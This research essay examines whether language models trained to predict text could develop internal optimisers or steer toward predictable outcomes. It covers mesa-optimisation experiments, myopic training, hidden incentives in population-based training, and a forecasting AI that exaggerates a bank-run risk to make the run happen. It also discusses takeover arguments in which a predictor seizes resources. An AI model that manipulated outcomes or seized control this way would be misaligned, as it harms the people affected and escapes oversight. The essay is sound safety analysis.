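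Cao and Vempala prove a lower bound on how much a network's loss can be reduced when a test can detect errors in its text. Suppose a test that reads ten tokens at a time flags the network's text 10 percentage points more often than real text. Then some adjustment to the network's probabilities would lower the loss by at least 0.00025 nats per token (the square of the test's advantage, divided by four times the number of tokens it reads). They use this bound to show that, at a suitably chosen size, a network with the lowest loss available produces text that no small test can reliably distinguish from the training data.

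This strongly supports the opposing argument, because removing a goal-directed bias that a small test could detect would lower the loss. However, the proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind GPTs, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do. It also doesn't cover a bias that only a very large computation could detect. The saving could be larger than the guaranteed minimum of 0.00025 nats, but if it were that small, there would be little pressure on training to remove the bias quickly.

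### Sparse data and unfamiliar inputs

The decomposition uses the true probabilities, but gradient descent fits only the recorded moves. If the records contain ten choices by the player with β = 1, there is about a 20% chance that at least nine of them are the better move. If nine are, the loss on the records is lowest at β = 2.20, and if all ten are, it keeps falling as β increases. Data from similar players can correct this overestimate of β, but the prediction then also depends on which players the network treats as similar.

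The loss may not favour any particular prediction on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because a context that never occurs in training has a weight of zero in the sum over contexts and contributes nothing to the gradient. For example, the predictor with b = 1 and k = 1 and the one with b = 3 and k = 1/3 make the same predictions on every training position. If their error models could not identify the player in an unfamiliar variant of chess and both returned k = 1, the first predictor would give the better move a probability of 0.731 and the second would give it 0.953. A network whose search selects by predictive loss could match both predictors throughout training and make a different prediction from either here.

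*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers a Bayesian predictor, which weighs the possible explanations of its data, as a model of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, even this ideal predictor has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because the data don't rule them out. The paper shows that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this even when it is penalized for departing from the predictor.

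The main concern in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* is text that depends on the predictor's own predictions. Suppose a newspaper prints a network's election forecast and some voters change their minds because of it. Several different forecasts might each come true, and the loss wouldn't favor one over another. Data collected before the network existed can't contain its forecasts, so ordinary training doesn't determine how the network behaves in these cases. The essay's guess is that purely predictive networks will make ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, rather than mistakes that serve a goal. It proposes tests of this but reports no results.

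Cohen and Hutter's argument is also weaker here. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. This is a good reason to doubt that an imitator would seize control in ordinary circumstances. But it also means that no record shows what a person would do if total control were within easy reach, so we can't infer from the loss on human records what an imitator would do in that situation.

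### What the argument rules out

With enough data and capacity, the argument rules out any redirection that worsens predictions on familiar inputs. If training with teacher forcing reaches the lowest loss, the output in the amateur's position can't come from a search for White's victory or from a long-run loss optimizer that favours the queen trade.

The argument doesn't rule out a single-step loss optimizer, since a successful one makes the same predictions as a faithful imitator. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* even calls the development of internal optimization "virtually inevitable", especially in networks that can take as many steps of computation as they need. The paper expresses doubt that a search could acquire a goal beyond the current prediction and keep it while training constantly corrects the network's outputs.

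Cohen and Hutter leave the same possibility open in their response to a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky. He argued that very good prediction requires deciding what to attend to and think about, and that these decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. Whatever made the decisions could then realise that it would predict even better by taking control of humanity and using all available resources for the task.

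Cohen and Hutter challenge only the last step. They call the part of the network that makes these decisions a subagent, and ask what it would learn about the consequences of its actions. During training, its actions have never visibly affected anything except the computation for the current prediction. The simplest model that fits this experience covers only that computation and ends with the prediction. Even if the network already knows a great deal about the world, it would need extra machinery to connect the subagent's actions to the rest of the world, and that machinery would never have been useful. So the subagent is unlikely to see taking control as an option.

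If they are right, the subagent is harmless, but it still searches for low loss on the current prediction. It would count as redirection if its machinery had first imitated planners.

Training doesn't necessarily favour a structure just because it is compatible with the lowest loss. A network that already predicts the true proportions can't lower its loss by looking ahead, so the gradient doesn't push it to replace imitated planning with a search for lower predictive loss. Real networks fall short of the true proportions, so any pressure towards such a search must come from the loss that training can still remove.

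## How could internal search lower the loss on the next token?

A network would gain nothing by searching over possible predictions for the one with the lowest expected loss. Each prediction is a set of probabilities for the next token, and to calculate its expected loss, the network must first estimate how likely each token is. That estimate is already the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

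Search can therefore help only while the network is still forming its estimate. The network might search over possible continuations of the text, hypotheses about the author, or computations to run before it answers. The important questions in each case are whether the search does more than inference (working out from the evidence how likely each outcome is) and whether it could pursue anything beyond the current prediction.

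### Looking ahead in the text

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet. After "Someone who handles financial records is", an author with "accountant" in mind writes "an", and one with "bookkeeper" in mind writes "a". If a network gives "accountant" a 70% chance of being the noun and "bookkeeper" a 30% chance, it should give "an" a probability of 70%. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that some language models represent the coming noun at this point and use it to choose the article.

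Some AI safety researchers suspect that a network could go further and learn something like beam search, a procedure for generating text that extends several partial continuations one word at a time and keeps only the few most probable after each word. Beam search normally runs in a program outside the network.

Suppose a network is predicting the last word of a line in a poem about cheese, and the next line has to rhyme with it. Based only on what suits cheese, the network gives "orange" a probability of 0.5, "gold" 0.3 and "white" 0.2. It then tries out continuations and finds that a sensible rhyming line follows "orange" 2% of the time, "gold" 60% and "white" 50%. Multiplying each probability by its rhyming rate and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.034, 0.621 and 0.345. If poets really choose in those proportions, the expected loss falls from 1.33 to 0.78, so training would favour weight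 changes that shifted the network's probabilities this way.

Looking ahead helps here only because of the rhyme test. Without the test, it would add no information, because the network's probability for a whole continuation is the product of its probabilities for the words. Adding up the probabilities of every continuation that starts with "orange" gives back the original 0.5. Beam search gives different probabilities, but they can easily be worse. For example, one word might have a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while another has a probability of 0.4 and only one. The most probable continuation then starts with the second word (0.4 against 0.06), although the first word is the better guess.

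The network could also produce the same probabilities without any search, by learning that "orange" has hardly any rhymes and assigning it a lower probability at the ends of lines.

An optimal predictor would not benefit from look-ahead. Its probability for "orange" already takes account of every way the poem could continue, including the poet's need for a rhyme. But training only ever produces a series of flawed predictors, and look-ahead might improve any of them, as defenders of the look-ahead hypothesis point out. They still need a reason to think that training will find look-ahead rather than some other improvement. For look-ahead to help, the network would have to be good enough to generate realistic continuations but bad at taking account of where they lead. A search would also use many weights, while a rule about rhymes might capture most of the benefit with fewer.

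Another problem with long look-ahead is that texts soon depart from any forecast. People mostly write to tell readers something they couldn't have worked out for themselves, and the network often lacks information about who is writing or for whom. If it predicts each word correctly 60% of the time, it gets a ten-word continuation exactly right only 0.6% of the time. This matters less than it seems to, because looking ahead rarely requires the exact words. In the cheese poem, all that matters is whether a rhyme is available.

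Some texts are also far more constrained than ordinary prose. A chess book might print a problem in which Black can force a win in six moves, followed by the solution. A network that finds the win can predict the whole solution, so a deep search would lower its loss.

Transformers, the networks behind GPT-type models, pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row such a search could take before each prediction. Beam search suits this design better than most optimization procedures because it can extend many candidates at once, but each extra word of look-ahead still takes more steps. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so a small change might turn a short look-ahead into a long one, whereas a transformer would probably have to learn the additional steps separately.

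An easy experiment would be to run beam search on top of a trained model, mix the result with the model's own probabilities, and check whether real text becomes more probable. An improvement would show that search can improve on the model's own predictions. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might already look ahead internally.

One proposal for preventing internal look-ahead is to skip any training update that moves the network's probabilities towards those of the version with beam search. But this would also stop the network from learning the simple rule about "orange", because the update depends on which probabilities improve, not on how the network computes them.

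Look-ahead is probably best understood as a way of doing inference. A network might keep track of several directions the text could take, such as whether the sentence is turning into a question or the story is heading for a sad ending, and weigh the next word by how likely each direction is. It considers alternatives, but it doesn't have to select one and steer towards it. In the chess problem, a search does select, but by whether Black wins, which makes it imitated planning. Neither case requires a search that selects by predictive loss. Nor does look-ahead by itself give the network any reason to care which continuation happens. (Whether a predictor might steer towards text that is easier to predict is a separate question.)

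### Working out who is writing

A network can also lower its loss by identifying the author. Suppose a chess player is equally likely to be an amateur, who picks the better of two moves with probability 0.731, or an expert, who picks it with probability 0.953. Before seeing any moves, the network should assign the better move a probability of 0.842. If the player then picks the worse move, the probability that the player is an amateur rises to 0.85, and the network should assign the better move a probability of 0.764 next time.

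This is Bayes' rule, which the general inductor in *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses to weigh hypotheses about where its data come from. The rule has a close connection to predictive loss:

weight of a hypothesis ∝ prior probability × e^(−its total loss on the text so far)

The bad move has a loss of 1.31 under the amateur hypothesis and 3.05 under the expert hypothesis, so the amateur hypothesis gains weight. Predictive loss can serve here as a criterion inside the network, but it is the loss on tokens that have already appeared, and using it this way is ordinary inference.

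A network can weigh two hypotheses about the author without searching. In practice there are far too many possible authors to weigh them all, so a network might search for the few that best explain the text and ignore the rest. Such a search would select hypotheses by how well they predict, and its only purpose would be to save computation. In the example, relying on the amateur hypothesis alone would give 0.731 instead of 0.764 and raise the expected loss by only about 0.003.

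The result of the search affects only the prediction, whichever author the search selects. Even if the selected hypothesis describes a player determined to win, using it doesn't make the network try to win.

### Choosing what to compute

People who solve hard problems have to choose what to think about. Someone with two weeks to answer a difficult mathematical question might break it into parts, work on one, and use the result to decide what to try next. A network predicting the answer can't try everything either, and if it breaks the question into unhelpful parts, it will find out little about what the person will write. This suggests that an efficient predictor of long human plans has to plan its thinking roughly as well as the person does, though not necessarily by the same steps. The argument is much weaker for questions that take a person a minute, since pattern recognition might be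 enough to predict those answers.

Developers don't have to build planning into a network for it to predict planners, just as they don't have to build in a faculty for weather for it to forecast rain. A learned model of a person could be far simpler than the person's brain and still predict most of what the person does. So we don't need to understand planning to build such a predictor. However, training could still create a competent planner whose workings nobody understands.

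The planning might also be primitive. Suppose a weather service has time to run only a few of its detailed simulations. It could train a small network to choose among them, rewarding it according to how much each simulation improved the forecast. The network would then be planning which computations to run based on predictive accuracy, and the reward would explain how it learned to do so.

Chess shows how that criterion can differ from a player's. Suppose White grabs the pawn with probability 0.60 if the queen would then be safe and 0.10 if Black could take the queen. If the predictor thinks the two cases equally likely, checking which one holds would lower its expected loss on whether White grabs the pawn by 0.148 nats. The predictor could instead check whether the knight sacrifice wins. White rarely sees that far ahead, so suppose White plays the sacrifice with probability 0.10 if it wins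 and 0.08 if it doesn't. With even odds again, this check lowers the expected loss on whether White gives up the knight by only 0.0006 nats, although a player who wants to win should care a great deal about whether the sacrifice works.

More generally, if the network's probabilities are right, then:

expected saving from a computation = I(next token; result of the computation)

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the result reduces uncertainty about the token. A network with limited capacity would have the lowest loss if it used that capacity for the computations with the highest value.

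This seems the most plausible way for redirection to lower the loss. Machinery that first chose which lines to examine by their effect on White's prospects could come to choose them by how much they reveal about White's next move. This would often change little, because the lines White examines are also the most informative ones. The difference matters when White searches for longer than the network can. The network then has to leave out most of White's search, and training rewards it for keeping the parts that reveal White's move.

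Even here, the network may not contain a search for low loss. Gradient descent could give the network a fixed habit, such as checking captures first, because the habit lowered the loss during training. Low loss would be the habit's purpose, in Hubinger and colleagues' terms, but nothing inside the network would have it as a goal. Redirection would require the network itself to compare computations by how much it estimated they would improve its prediction.

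### When the planning is good and the goal is wrong

A predictor that plans competently could still misjudge what a person is trying to achieve. Suppose it works out the person's goal and then predicts a good plan for reaching it. On familiar tasks it identifies the goal correctly and predicts accurately. On an unfamiliar task it might get the goal wrong and output a competent plan for something the person never wanted. Someone using the predictor for advice could mistake this for the plan the person would have made. The danger comes from predictors that are accurate most of the time, because a perfectly accurate one would not make this error.

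Training can correct mistakes like this when they show up in the training data. If a slightly different model would understand the person better, examples that distinguish the two models will favour the better one. Training also doesn't have to consider every possible model one by one. If models differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations, but a learner that can fix one feature at a time has only 20 changes to consider at each step. The worry, however, is about tasks unlike anything in the training data, where we can't rely on training to have corrected the mistake.

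The failure would be serious, but it isn't redirection, because the predictor's search still selects plans by the goal it attributes to the person. The predictor has attributed the wrong goal, which would raise its predictive loss.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that predictors that manage their own computation might search for new algorithms, besides choosing among procedures they already have, and that such a search could find and run a program with harmful goals. Unlike an agent with good values, a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid creating such a program. Suggested remedies include training the model to audit its own searches and having it reason in many small steps that people can inspect, so that no single pass through the network is powerful enough to search for algorithms. Both remedies require oversight to become good enough before these internal searches become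 dangerous.

The paper's other concern, which resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, is that a predictor might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. To prevent this, the model must respect a boundary between itself and the world. It would be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it does, so the paper's hope is that the right boundary is the natural one to learn, or that tools for inspecting networks will help.

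Choosing computations is thus the kind of search with the clearest path to effects outside the prediction. But a network that chooses which chess line to examine would still have to take the large extra step of recognizing that a data centre could examine more lines. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that training would lead a network to take that step.

### An optimizer that training built from scratch

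Researchers have trained networks in which something like an optimizer of prediction error appears. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen rule for producing each item from the one before, with some noise, so the networks couldn't memorize the rule and had to infer it from the earlier items. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a network's predictions improve as it processes more examples, although its weights stay the same.

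In the simplest version of the task, an item s is a list of numbers and the rule multiplies it by a matrix. The hypothesis is that the network forms its own estimate of this matrix, Φ, by reducing its error on the items it has already seen:

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_(i+1) − Φs_i‖²

The sum runs over every pair of neighbouring items so far. (If the noise is normally distributed and has a fixed size, minimizing squared error is equivalent to minimizing predictive loss.)

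A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can perform one step of gradient descent on this error. Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and the network starts from Φ = 0. For each earlier pair, the layer multiplies the error of the initial guess by the pair's first item and by the current item, 2. The pair 8, 4 gives 4 × 8 × 2 = 64, and the pair 4, 2 gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. Multiplying their sum by a step size of 0.01 gives a prediction of 0.8. An explicit step of gradient descent changes Φ from 0 to 0.4, which gives the same prediction, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

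The true next item is 1, because the sequence halves each time. von Oswald and colleagues show that additional layers can close this gap by first rescaling the current item. In the example, these layers would divide the current item, 2, by 80, the sum of the squares of 8 and 4, to get 0.025. A single gradient step of size 1 then gives 32 × 0.025 + 8 × 0.025 = 1. With more layers, a simplified transformer can approach the estimate of Φ with the least squared error, apart from a small adjustment that discourages extreme values.

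This construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that transformers can implement many algorithms, but that whether training finds the weights for those algorithms is a separate question.

In the simplest case, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without the usual softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions). Training produced weights that closely matched the construction, and the layer made the same predictions as one gradient step with a learned step size and starting point. In deeper networks of this type, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy.

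The evidence for complete transformers is less direct. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring items, which the later steps of the proposed algorithm require. Through the later layers, probes could recover the next item and the rescaled current item more and more accurately. As sequences got longer, the errors of three- and seven-layer networks also fell almost exactly as the algorithm's errors did after three and seven steps. The algorithm's step sizes and other settings were chosen to make it predict best, not to make it resemble the networks, so the match is impressive. But different algorithms can have the same error curve, and probes can find information that a network doesn't use.

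von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer. It adjusts an internal model to reduce prediction error, which makes it the clearest experimental example of a network that optimizes something like its own training objective. The error it reduces is the error on items it has already read, however, and it uses the adjusted model to predict the next one. The mechanism also doesn't obviously meet Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. A single attention layer can carry out the gradient step without ever calculating the error that the step reduces.

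The algorithm only performs inference. It amounts to finding the most probable rule given the sequence so far, using the correct assumptions about how the sequences arise. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents two main accounts of in-context learning, that the network imitates gradient descent and that it infers a hidden task from the examples. In these experiments, both accounts describe the same computation.

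The training data contained rules and noise but no planners, so this optimizer did not grow out of imitated planning. The experiments support the claim that gradient descent can create an optimizer of prediction error when one is useful, but they provide no evidence that it can do so by repurposing machinery for modelling people. If anything, they make repurposing look less necessary, because training can apparently build an optimizer without it.

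### Do language models learn this way?

It is much less clear that large language models use the same mechanism. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticized earlier work that explained in-context learning as gradient descent. They point out that although some weights can make a transformer perform gradient descent, ordinary training on text may not lead to them. Many of the earlier experiments also trained networks directly on small learning problems, such as fitting a line to points.

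That last objection applies less directly to the networks trained on sequences, which only predicted the next item. But each sequence was in effect a new learning problem of the same kind, whereas ordinary text is far more varied.

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights that the earlier construction requires with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In a model of that size, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero, but the real matrices had far fewer entries close to zero. This is evidence against that construction, although a network could implement the same algorithm with its information arranged differently.

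Their comparison of behaviour is more informative. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight worked examples in its prompt, on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, and separately used gradient descent to fine-tune the model on the same examples. If the two processes were equivalent, changing the order of the examples should affect both in the same way. Gradient descent on a whole batch doesn't depend on the order, but the model's answers to the prompts did. Those answers were also more sensitive to order than the results of versions of gradient descent that do depend on it.

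Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%. The model generally did better after reading a few examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize the task from the prompt and use what it already knows about that task. This would be inference about the task, like working out whether a chess player is an amateur or an expert.

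These results are good evidence that reading examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model on them, but they don't rule out gradient descent on a small model somewhere inside LLaMA-7B. Shen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only one matrix in a middle or deep layer, but acknowledge they could not check every possible part of the network. They treat the equivalence as an open hypothesis. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly describes the analogy with gradient descent as limited to mathematical equivalence.

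von Oswald and colleagues provide some evidence about what a learned optimizer does when its task changes. They gave their sequence predictors a list of inputs and labels in which each label depended only on the input before it. The networks learned from these examples without further training, so the mechanism was general enough to serve a new purpose. But they also kept predicting each item from the previous one, as they had in training, and so used each label to predict the next, unrelated input. As a result, their predictions got slightly worse before they improved. Training a single separator token to put between the examples removed much of the problem.

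## Would a predictor give up accuracy now to make later text easier?

A long-run loss optimizer could make its current prediction worse to make later text easier to predict, while a network that looks ahead only to improve its current prediction would gain nothing by doing so. In the chess game with altered rules, the long-run optimizer gave the queen trade too high a probability because the trade led to a simpler game. Whether training favours such a network depends on how the loss on later tokens can affect an earlier prediction. Later losses can change what the network computes at earlier positions, because later positions use the results. They could also change which token the network favours, but only if that choice affected the text that follows, and under teacher forcing that text is fixed in advance.

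In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) draws the same distinction. AI safety researchers call a system myopic if it ignores the long term. Janus argues that language models are not myopic about accuracy, because training improves their predictions over the whole sequence, but calls the training "consequence-blind" because the text is already fixed.

### How later losses shape earlier computation

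A transformer computes hidden states at every token. These are lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results, and later positions can read them through attention. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the word after "Tower" is easy to guess, and knowing the tower's location hardly helps. Yet janus cites interpretability research showing that language models look up such facts as soon as they read the name. The loss on "Paris" can explain this, because its gradient passes back through attention to the computation at "Tower".

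Let L_j be the expected loss at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the network uses them at position i. The gradient is then

∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂L_j/∂θ_i

The weights are the same at every position, so training adds all these terms together. The terms with j = i train the computation at position i to improve the prediction made there, and the terms with j > i train it to help with later predictions.

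In a comment under janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld used a small model to show which parts of a network these later terms affect. One part interprets an input. Another uses that interpretation to predict a first value, and a third uses the interpretation and the true first value to predict a second value. The losses on both predictions train the part that interprets the input. If that part lacks the capacity to serve both predictions fully, training will reduce accuracy on one when that improves the other by more.

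No gradient from the loss on the second value reaches the part that outputs the first prediction. Suppose the input is 10 and the two values are the 10th and 11th Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. The part predicting 55 could output 55.0000000000034, with the 9th number, 34, in the last decimals, so that the part predicting 89 would only have to add 34 and 55. But the part predicting 89 receives the true 55 instead of that output. The extra digits only make the first prediction worse, so training would remove them.

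### What preparation costs

A hidden state can help later positions without making the current prediction less accurate. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why hidden states help later positions. In "pre-caching", the network computes something irrelevant to the current token because later positions may need it. In "breadcrumbs", later positions reuse what the current prediction needed anyway. To test these explanations, they compared ordinary networks with networks trained without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training.

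The first experiment used a task in which preparing for later steps is useful. At each step the network receives a random number x and a switch. It must return x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one per step and store it.

Ordinary training found this solution. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with the switch on 1% of the time, when each stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10.

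In ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading hidden states from the ordinary network | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept most of the benefit of earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The third row comes closest to measuring how much accuracy a network gives up to prepare for later text. The network in that row could be used entirely to predict the next token, because the ordinary network had done the preparation, but it improved by only 0.02 nats. The myopic network also predicted better than the ordinary one near the start of a text, then fell behind as the earlier text grew longer.

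Larger networks may prepare more. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia language models, the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest they tried. But they started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the switch in methods may account for some of the gap. Informal experiments by janus and others at the company Conjecture found a similar trend in networks trained from scratch, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but janus has no figures to share and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

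Another experiment shows a network preparing for later tokens while it predicts trivial ones. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. When they increased that length from five digits to ten, the ordinary network became more accurate and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network had apparently learned to use the zeros as extra time to compute.

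A predictor does give up a little accuracy on the current token to predict later tokens better, by dividing its capacity between them. Misreporting its probabilities would not help, because the most accurate ones it can compute with the capacity left for the current token still score best. This trade-off doesn't require a search inside the network. Gradient descent makes it during training by adding up the losses across tokens, and the network can simply learn to look up where the Eiffel Tower is.

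### A fork with one easy branch

To see how steering would differ, suppose a text reaches a fork where token A comes next with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. Only one token can follow A, while eight are equally likely after B. The network has learned all of these probabilities. If it outputs them, its expected loss at the fork is 0.673 nats. Its loss on the following token is zero after A and ln 8 = 2.079 nats after B, which averages 0.832 nats.

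Now suppose the network gives A, the easy branch, a probability of 0.9. Its loss on the fork rises to 0.984. Under teacher forcing, the recorded text still takes branch B 40% of the time, so the later loss stays at 0.832 and the total loss rises.

The result reverses if the network's sample determines which branch the text follows, while the training program still scores the prediction at the fork against the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The text then reaches the hard branch only 10% of the time, and the later loss falls to 0.208.

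| Probability given to A | Loss at the fork | Total, fixed text | Total, network's sample decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 1.505 | 1.505 |
| 0.86 | 0.877 | 1.709 | 1.168 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 1.816 | 1.192 |

When the text is fixed, the honest prediction has the lower total loss, 1.505 against 1.816 for the distorted one. When the predictor's own sample decides which branch the text takes at the fork, the distorted prediction has the lower loss, 1.192 against 1.505. Total loss is then lowest when the predictor gives the easier branch a probability of about 0.86. Above that, the extra loss at the fork outweighs the savings later.

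Even then, training need not find the distortion. Suppose the program draws a token from the network, continues along that branch, computes both losses and adjusts the weights in the usual way. Drawing a token is a discrete step, and the ordinary gradient doesn't pass through it. The derivative with respect to the probability of A, which I'll call q, comes only from the loss at the fork:

−0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

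This derivative is zero at q = 0.6, so gradient descent stays at the honest report even though a lower total loss is available. To reach that lower loss, training would have to include the effect of q on which branch comes next, which adds −2.079 to the derivative. Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning estimate this missing term by making samples more likely when low losses follow them. Training many networks and keeping those with the lowest total loss would also reward the distortion, because a network that reported 0.86 would be chosen over one that reported 0.6, whatever its gradient was.

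### Training methods that reveal the incentive

Experiments on very small learners support this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built "unit tests" in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its current expected squared error rises by at least 0.25, but the other number stops varying on the next step and is then trivial to predict.

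The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Only the current reward counts in the agent's training, so it should always defect.

Learners with plain gradient training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then kept the loss and reward the same and added only population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, either distorting their predictions or cooperating with their future selves.

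Failures occurred even when the replacement happened after every step, so no learner's score covered more than one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner's habits persist. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current score already includes the benefit. A short scoring window therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

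Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed for a similar reason, even though it uses no population. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward on the current step than cooperating. But the agent mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, so defecting can seem no better than cooperating. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

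Krueger and colleagues reduced the failures by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice went to another. This usually reduced bad behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests faster and further. The designers built that simulation so that any recommender changes its users to some extent.

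Language-model developers also choose between whole models, often by comparing their loss on held-out text. That text is as fixed as the training text, so this selection doesn't reward steering. It could if developers compared models by their loss on text that the models had influenced.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

In the fork, the network affected only later tokens. A prediction can also change the probability of the event it predicts, as when a printed election forecast changes some readers' votes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what a forecaster should report in such cases to get the best expected score. The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches the probability that results once the forecast is public, which makes an honest forecast a fixed point.

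One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. The more likely it says a run is, the more readers withdraw their money. If it reports a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected losses under the log score, which is the negative of a language model's loss, are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325. The forecaster gets the lowest loss, about 0.252, by reporting roughly 97%, which makes the actual probability about 94%. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would exaggerate the danger and help cause the run, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

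Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, beyond this example and under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from making it. In 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, under a different scoring rule, the distance between the two averaged 0.10. With only two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can make this gap as small as we like, but it must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this for every case in which the forecast's influence stays within a given bound. A language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens, so replacing cross-entropy with another proper scoring rule would not solve the problem in general.

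These results describe a forecaster that chooses the best-scoring report, and gradient descent need not produce one. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse training in which the network makes a forecast, the outcome occurs, and a gradient step improves the forecast for that outcome. Because the step ignores any effect of the forecast on the outcome, it moves the forecast towards f(p) on average. If training converges, it converges to an honest forecast.

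In the bank example, ordinary training moves a forecast that starts just below 60% down to 10%, and one that starts just above 60% up to 90%. So it could still produce a forecaster that helps cause a bank run, but whether it does depends on the starting forecast. The training doesn't select the run for being easy to predict. Treutlein and Hudson point out that training by policy gradients would instead push toward the 97% forecast. A search for learning algorithms with the lowest accumulated loss would also favor that forecast.

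This is reassuring about the training signal. But a predictor that optimized long-run loss and correctly modeled its training text as fixed would also report honest probabilities throughout training. It could then start steering toward text that is easier to predict once people used it to generate text.

### Looking for steering in language models

Murphy and Megan ran an early test on language models in *Steering Behaviour* (2022). Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between option A, a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and option B, a polite offer of help. They measured only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They reasoned that a model that anticipated writing out the abuse might avoid the letter "A", even though the letter itself is harmless.

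They used 1,088 such prompts, along with 1,122 control prompts in which both options were toxic or both were helpful. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly favoured the letter of the helpful option. The plain GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. (The prompts combined about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates, so the evidence is thinner than the totals suggest.)

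Murphy and Megan later realized that this didn't show what they had hoped. A model might avoid "A" just because the letter is next to abuse in the prompt, without anticipating anything it would write. They planned to check whether models steer harder when the prompt implies they must repeat the whole option.

The test also measures whether a model steers away from toxic text, which an assistant has been trained to avoid. A model optimizing long-run loss would steer towards predictable text instead, so the null result for plain GPT-3 is weak evidence either way on whether a predictor would give up accuracy now to make later text easier.

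A footnote in the same post proposes a more relevant test. The training text contains the word "this" 10,000 times. It is followed by an ordinary sentence 9,999 times and once by an odd string of symbols, then a long run of the letter "a". A calibrated predictor would give the odd string a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this". A predictor that steered toward easier text would give it a much higher probability, because the run of "a"s is extremely easy to predict.

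Networks can misjudge the probability of rare events for reasons unrelated to steering, so the experiment would need a control, such as an equally rare string followed by random letters. If the network overestimated the probability of only the string that led to easily predicted text, that would be evidence of steering. Murphy and Megan said they would be surprised to find steering in GPT-3, and in theory it would be just as surprising in any model trained only on fixed text.

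Results from running the prisoner's dilemma on a finished language model would be harder to interpret. If the model cooperated with its future self, it might be imitating a far-sighted person, which would be accurate prediction.

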